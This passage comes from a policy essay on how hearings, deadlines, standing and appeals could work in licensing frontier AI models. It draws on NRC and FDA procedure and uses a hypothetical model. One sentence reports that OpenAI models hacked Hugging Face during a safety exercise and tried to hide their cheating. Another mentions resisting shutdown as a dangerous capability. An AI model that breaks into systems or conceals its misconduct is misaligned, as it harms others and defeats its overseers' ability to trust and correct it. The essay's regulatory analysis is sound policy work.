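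The bill contains no hearing or appeal because the department wouldn't approve or refuse models. But a company complies only if it has handed over what the department requested, and the department has no deadline for finishing its requests. The sponsors may not have intended this, but officials who disliked a model could keep asking for more data, and the company would have no refusal to contest. Vanda had the same difficulty with the FDA, but it could point to a 180-day limit in the statute.

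Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, with advice from a board of independent experts.

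The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and have the agency supervise the destruction of any that exists. A company that broke the rules could face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If the danger is as great as they believe, it would be strange to wait for an emergency before acting, as the FRONTIER Act does.

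The sponsors' definition of superintelligence would cause many disputes. It includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some of today's models arguably meet that description. A developer would want to contest a finding that its model is superintelligent before the agency destroyed the model, but the sponsors' summary does not mention hearings, the burden of proof or appeals.

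### The proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar bill (sponsors' summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could do | Suspend a model in an emergency | Ask a court to block a model | Bar release by a developer that does not take part in testing | Pause advanced development and ban superintelligence |
| Who is heard | The developer | The Commerce Department and the developer, in court | No hearing | Not stated |
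| Deadline | 10 days to request a hearing, 30 to decide it | None reported | None for finishing the tests | Not stated |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, who needs "adequate evidence" | On the department, with no deference from the court | Not stated | Not stated |
| Public's role | Comments on rules, and access to redacted reports and final orders | None reported in the court case | None | An advisory board of experts |
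| Appeal | District court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | Not reported | No special route | Not stated |

If Congress passed either of the last two bills without adding a hearing, *Vermont Yankee* would generally keep the courts from requiring one. A company about to lose its model could argue that the Constitution entitles it to more procedure, because Rehnquist's opinion left that possibility open for decisions that single out very few people. A member of the public who feared the same model would have a much weaker claim, because the decision would not single her out.

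## How nuclear and drug procedures would work on a frontier model

Suppose Congress required a licence to release a frontier model and copied the hearing rules from the NRC or the FDA. On 1 March 2027, a developer applies to release a model called Heron to the public. A retired virologist in Ohio reads the developer's published test results and thinks they understate how much Heron could help someone grow a dangerous virus. She wants the developer to answer her before the release.

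### The earlier debate

Heron is imaginary, but people have been comparing AI with medicines and reactors for several years. At the start of 2023, both company leaders and regulators were calling for checks on AI before it reached the market, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) was an early attempt to apply the FDA's methods to foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies use to build other products.

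Much of the attraction of premarket review was that, as the AI Now Institute (2024) pointed out, it makes the manufacturer prove that its product is safe instead of leaving the public or enforcement officials to find the harm afterwards. But the institute also thought that the FDA's approach suited finished applications much better than foundation models, where the difficulties might be intractable. Testers can check whether a program that reads chest X-rays does that one job safely, but they can't list every job that people will give Heron.

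Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell took these doubts further in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought it was hard to define the product a regulator would approve. They also noted that nobody understands the possible harms well enough to estimate their probability, that harms could spread from one place to another, and that many organizations work on a model before it reaches a user. They did not rule out licensing, but they expected regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

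Others have concentrated on designing the licence. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) bases its scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) borrows from the FAA, the FDA and the NRC. It favours the FDA's contact with companies at every stage of development and the NRC's insistence on features that prevent accidents. For AI, such features might include cutting a model off from outside networks and stopping anyone from copying it out of the building.

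These proposals are most detailed about what a developer must prove and when. Whether the virologist may dispute that proof is a separate choice, and the two agencies would treat her very differently.

### Heron at each agency

Heron would probably go on the NRC's Standard track, like a reactor without an approved design. The virologist would have to file her petition by 30 April, and a licensing board would rule on it around 6 July. If the board admitted her contention, she would get the developer's documents and could submit evidence, and the board would decide the dispute by 18 November. If the law made the agency wait for the hearing, the developer could not release its finished model for almost nine months.

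On the FDA's timetable for new drugs, the agency would aim to decide by about the end of February 2028. Like the man with the sleeping pill, the virologist could send in her views, but the developer would not have to answer them before the release.

### How quickly models replace one another

The government cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. In March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to finish most contested cases in eight to 14 months, much longer than the 57 days between GPT-5.6's clearance and Astra's release.

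| Procedure | Time | 57-day gaps that fit into it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency hearing | Up to 40 days | Less than one |
| NRC Expedited track | 147 to 162 days | Nearly three |
| FDA's statutory period for a new drug | 180 days | Three |
| NRC Standard track, one round of contentions | 262 days | Between four and five |
| FDA's usual target for a new drug | About a year | Six |
| Makena, from proposal to decision | 30 months | 16 |

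The table somewhat exaggerates the problem. It relies on one gap at one company, and a small group of partners had had GPT-5.6 since 26 June, which makes the gap 69 days. OpenAI must also have been working on Astra well before GPT-5.6 came out, and a regulator could have been reviewing Astra during that time.

Under Salvador's scheme, a developer would need permission before training any model above a high threshold of computing power. During training, it would work with the regulator on a list of requirements and plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and if the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for releasing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual version, in which companies would at first only notify the government before a large training run. Later they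 might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and eventually get approval.

If Heron's review had begun when its training did, the virologist could have challenged the test plan while the developer could still easily change it. But like a neighbour contesting a combined reactor licence, she would have had to find flaws in something that did not exist yet.

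The rules could also go out of date. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House budget office to review a significant proposed rule, usually 30 to 60 for public comments, and up to 90 for a review of the final version. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wanted to put identical questions to ten or more companies, the Paperwork Reduction Act could require another 208 days by their count, though the steps they list add up to 268.

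They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this. Exemptions would help the agency keep up, but commenting on the testing rules might be the virologist's only chance to influence them. After *Vermont Yankee*, a court could not order the agency to give her another. Congress could instead let an urgent testing rule take effect at once, then require the agency to invite comments and confirm or replace the rule by a set date.

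### When the model changes during the hearing

On 15 June, before the board has ruled on the virologist's petition, the developer finishes a new version of Heron that is better at planning laboratory work. If the board ignores the new version, the parties will spend the summer arguing about a model the developer no longer wants to release.

The developer could amend its application, as reactor companies often do, and the virologist could file a new contention about the laboratory planning. The NRC's timetable seems to leave room for a second hearing, which could run until about April 2028. A developer that finished a version every 57 days would have produced six new versions by then. The NRC's proposed closure date would also have made late changes harder to dispute, and for a model those changes could easily be the ones most worth disputing.

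The NRC's treatment of small changes to existing reactors would suit software better. The NRC receives so many proposed license amendments that it generally announces them in monthly batches, and people challenge only a few. It can let an amendment take effect during a hearing if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration".

An AI agency could use a similar system for a version of Heron that is cheaper to run or writes better Portuguese. The agency would have to decide in advance which changes need more scrutiny. For example, it could require new tests whenever a developer lets a model use a new tool, weakens a filter, or adds more than a set amount of training. No list of changes will completely solve the problem of defining the product, which Carpenter and Ezell raise. Salvador warns that new abilities can appear in unpredictable jumps, so a change that looks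 minor could still be dangerous.

### Who could join the case

A nuclear licensing board would ask the virologist where she lives, which makes sense for a reactor because an accident does the most damage nearby. But her risk from Heron doesn't depend on how close she lives to the data centre that runs it, since someone could use the model to start an epidemic anywhere. If the agency accepted a general risk of this kind, everyone in the country could join the hearing, but if it required a risk specific to her, probably nobody could.

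Congress could name the states as parties. The NRC already spares a reactor's host state from proving standing, and every state is exposed to Heron. States have lawyers, and voters can remove officials who make bad decisions. But each of the 50 states could file its own petition, and a state's position may change at the next election, as it did in Texas. The law could limit the states to one or two joint cases on each model.

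A public advocate would be an office whose only job was to argue for people at risk. Many US states have a similar office for electricity prices. The office could employ its own testers, get security clearances for its staff and learn from one case to the next, none of which the virologist can do alone. A president could appoint an advocate who never objects, so the position would need a fixed term and its own budget.

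Congress could also let the agency accredit groups that have relevant experts and can protect confidential information. An accredited group would not have to prove its standing for each model. The agency would be choosing its own critics, which is uncomfortable, but published criteria and a right to appeal a rejection would help.

Under any of these arrangements, the virologist could take her evidence to someone with the right to use it. Relying only on a public advocate is risky because the advocate might not be interested. If the states and the advocate decline to raise the issue, she should probably be able to file a contention herself.

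### What an outsider could write

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing their tests and results. Suppose Heron's card reports on page 74 that the model gave little useful help with 40 questions about growing viruses, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The virologist notices that the testers did not let the model search the web, although the public version can.

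She could turn this into a good contention by citing page 74, identifying the rule that requires developers to test a model as people will use it, and explaining from her own experience why access to published methods would matter. She would only have to show that the test does not support the developer's conclusion, not that Heron is dangerous.

Other objections would need more than the card:

| What she suspects | What she could cite from the card | What else she would need |
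|---|---|---|
| The developer tested an earlier version | Version names and dates | Nothing |
| Nobody tested Heron with web search | The description of the test | Nothing |
| The 40 questions were too easy | Any examples it prints | The full set, which might help an attacker |
| The filter misses a request split across several conversations | Probably nothing | A chance to test the model, or records of the developer's tests |
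| Employees had doubts that the card leaves out | Nothing | Internal messages |

Outside reviewers already do something like the easier part of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety plans against a list of criteria and quoted the passages behind each grade. It gave Amazon 10% on whether it had designated people to advise and challenge management about risk. Amazon's plan describes which executives receive the test results and approve a release, but the reviewers found no clear mention of anyone whose role was to challenge them. An outsider could raise that as a contention of omission. Amazon may have such people and not have mentioned them, so it should get a chance to reply.

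A developer can make outsiders' work harder by publishing less, so a licensing law would have to specify what a system card must contain. Some existing rules cover part of this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), European Union rules require companies to give their reasons for releasing a model. A full safety case would be even more useful to the virologist because it sets out each step of the argument, so she could dispute one step without attacking the rest.

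The agency could handle the confidential material with the NRC's system for sensitive security documents. It should be more careful about copying the NRC's new disclosure rule, which generally leaves out internal text messages, because an engineer at a software company may have written down her doubts only in a chat channel.

### Who could sit on an expert panel

When the FDA wants a cardiologist's opinion, it can usually find several who have no connection with the company seeking approval. An AI agency would have fewer independent experts to choose from. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at a developer, and may still own its shares or hope to work for another. University researchers may depend on a developer for funding or access to its models. People at non-profits may have no financial interest but strong public views. Scher, for example, works at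 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues against building superintelligence.

The shortage is less serious if most of the panel members are not AI researchers. The virologist knows little about how Heron works, but she can judge whether its answers would help someone in a laboratory. A panel on Heron might have three people like her, two security specialists, a statistician and only two experts on AI models. The agency could also hire some members full time, as the NRC does with its technical judges, and make them sell their shares first.

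Panel members would need time with the model before they voted. Briefing papers two business days before the meeting, as in the FDA's deramiocel case, would not be enough. A panel probably cannot review every version properly, so the agency might reserve panel review for models that raise new safety questions, as the NRC is doing with its reactor committee. The agency should not decide alone which questions are new, because it could then avoid the panel whenever it expected unwelcome advice.

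### Letters that say "not yet"

Suppose the agency has its own doubts about Heron. In July it writes to the developer that it cannot approve the model yet and asks for two more tests. Under the rule for drugs, the letter would not be final agency action, so the developer could not challenge it in court.

Vanda spent years getting past that rule, but it could expect its drug to be much the same at the end. Heron's developer would probably have lost interest in the model by the time it had forced a final refusal and won in court. A developer would almost always do better to run the two tests, or to move on to its next model and hope for a more favorable decision. The agency could therefore control releases for years without a court reviewing its reasons.

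Such letters might also raise a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a licensing system even if it did restrict speech. But courts care about delay when officials decide in advance what people may publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law partly because it did not ensure a prompt decision by a judge.

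According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people need "a credible second look" to include an impartial reviewer, a defined timetable, and an explanation and remedy that make sense. The reviewer must be able to see the record, and a company that offers appeals should not choose which ones the reviewer may hear. Likewise, an agency should not decide for itself whether its refusals can go to court.

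A simple solution is to let the developer demand a final answer at any time and give the agency perhaps 30 days to provide one. The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, as Salvador notes, the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and if it didn't act, the company could go ahead. That default would be reckless for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, the developer could go straight to court, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

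Some developers would rather talk with the agency privately than be refused publicly, and they could choose not to request a final decision. Even then, the agency should have to disclose that it asked for a delay. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, whatever authority it uses, and suggests that Congress might be able to override the restriction.

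### Who could sue over an approval

Suppose the agency approves Heron. If Congress copied the Hobbs Act, only a "party aggrieved" could challenge the approval in court. If the law also gave outsiders no right to intervene, as in the FDA's approval process, the developer would be the only party, and it has no reason to challenge its own licence.

This would affect more than the virologist's case. The agency would face legal risk only when it refused a model, and a refusal could mean months in court. Over several years, its lawyers would come to worry about refusals and its staff would explain them much more carefully. Judges would also hear only developers' arguments about what the law means, so precedents would probably come to favour developers.

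Congress could avoid this by letting outsiders become parties, or by opening the courts to any "person" the decision harms. The second option would have a limited effect, because federal courts require a concrete injury whatever the statute says, and the virologist's share of a risk to everyone might not qualify. A state that had to stockpile vaccines because of Heron would have a better claim, and so might a company that a model had already attacked.

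### Settling common questions by rule

A hearing on Heron would be much shorter if the board did not have to decide what counts as a good virus test. The agency could settle that by rule, along with how securely developers must store their models and how many attempts testers must make to defeat a filter. The board would then consider only whether Heron met the rules and whether it could do anything new.

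The NRC does this with standard reactor designs. According to Morgan Lewis, it has also begun to reuse other agencies' work, under a rule of 26 October 2026 on information from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have authorized. An AI agency could similarly rely on tests that other agencies had already run, but it would have to let opposing parties see them. The present voluntary framework does not provide that access.

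The drawback is that a mistake in a rule affects every model. The NRC's nuclear waste table led to nine years in court. An AI agency could limit the damage by making each testing rule expire after a year or so. It could also let the virologist argue that the rule does not fit Heron, if she has evidence of an ability nobody considered when the agency wrote the rule.

### Licensing the developer

The agency could instead license the developer's safety system and let the developer release models under that licence. This is roughly how aircraft regulation works, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a design and separately approves a company to build copies of it. A board would periodically examine, for example every two years, how the developer tests its models, who can stop a release, and how it guards against theft. A new model would need its own hearing only if it exceeded a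 stated danger level.

This would solve most of the timing problem, because a safety system changes more slowly than a model. It would also cover what happens before release. Axios reported that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating. A hearing on whether to release those models would have come too late to prevent the hack. Salvador similarly argues for regulating from early development onwards, because a developer could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it, and thieves could steal it.

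But a developer with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model. The virologist's objection is about one test of one model, and a hearing held 18 months earlier on the company's procedures would not have covered it. The system also depends on an honest person to decide whether a model has crossed the danger level.

### Hearings after release

A third possibility is to let the developer release Heron on 1 March and hold the hearing afterwards. The hearing would not delay the developer unless it lost the case. The virologist would also have better evidence, because she could test Heron herself. Anyone with an account could ask it difficult questions and record the answers, whereas a reactor's neighbour cannot test how it would withstand a flood.

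Holding the hearing after release works only if the agency can undo the release. A developer that runs Heron on its own computers can switch it off, or block one kind of request, within hours. If the developer publishes the weights, people will keep copies that nobody can recall. An agency could therefore hold the hearing after release for a model that stays on the developer's computers, and before release for one whose weights the developer wants to publish. Even a model that the developer can switch off might do irreversible harm in its first week, so the agency would still need a short check before release and the power to suspend the model.

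The other risk is that the product stays on sale during a long dispute, as Makena did. A fixed hearing date would help, and so would a licence that expired if the developer caused the delay.

### Delay, capture, secrets and rivals

The most common objection to these procedures is delay, and an AI developer probably has more to lose from a lost month than a reactor company. A regulator could limit the delay by starting the dispute during training and hearing only material objections. Hearings are also often not the slowest step. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) discusses NuScale, a company that designs small reactors. Its NRC review involved $500 million in costs and 4,000 requests for more information. The paper attributes these to the formal exchanges between the company and the agency, and proposes using AI agents to speed them up. An AI regulator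 could try this too, but there would be a conflict of interest if the applicant had made the agent reading its application.

Delay also does less harm if the agency matches the review to the risk. A hospital scheduling tool, for example, does not need the same evidence as a model that can design proteins. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's flexibility about what counts as proof could answer some complaints that FDA-style regulation is too burdensome.

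Regulatory capture is a harder problem to answer. Salvador regards the small number of frontier models as an advantage, because a regulator would have few to review. But the regulator would also deal regularly with the same few companies and probably recruit from them. Giving outsiders a right to be heard would partly remedy this by bringing in people who do not depend on the companies. That right could also help the largest developers, however, if it made hearings so expensive that smaller ones could not afford to apply, which is a good reason to require licences only above a high threshold.

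People could argue about Heron at the hearing without having a copy of it. The virologist could test the model on a locked computer at the agency, and the board could read the dangerous questions in a closed session. Each extra person with access still adds some risk of a leak, so there is a case for relying mainly on a public advocate with a few cleared staff. The agency itself may be the better target for a thief, because it would hold every developer's secrets. Salvador wants it to have strong information and personnel security before any licensing begins.

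Finally, a rival developer could intervene to keep Heron off the market for a few months, much as drug companies have used citizen petitions against cheaper competitors. But a rival might also be the only outsider who understands the flaw, so the agency could accept its evidence without making it a party. The rival then could not appeal or drag out the case. Petitioners would have to disclose who was paying them, because otherwise a rival could object through a group it funded. Filing an objection should never delay a release by itself. An AI agency could extend the NRC's proposal on late contentions by treating no contention as pending until a board had admitted it.
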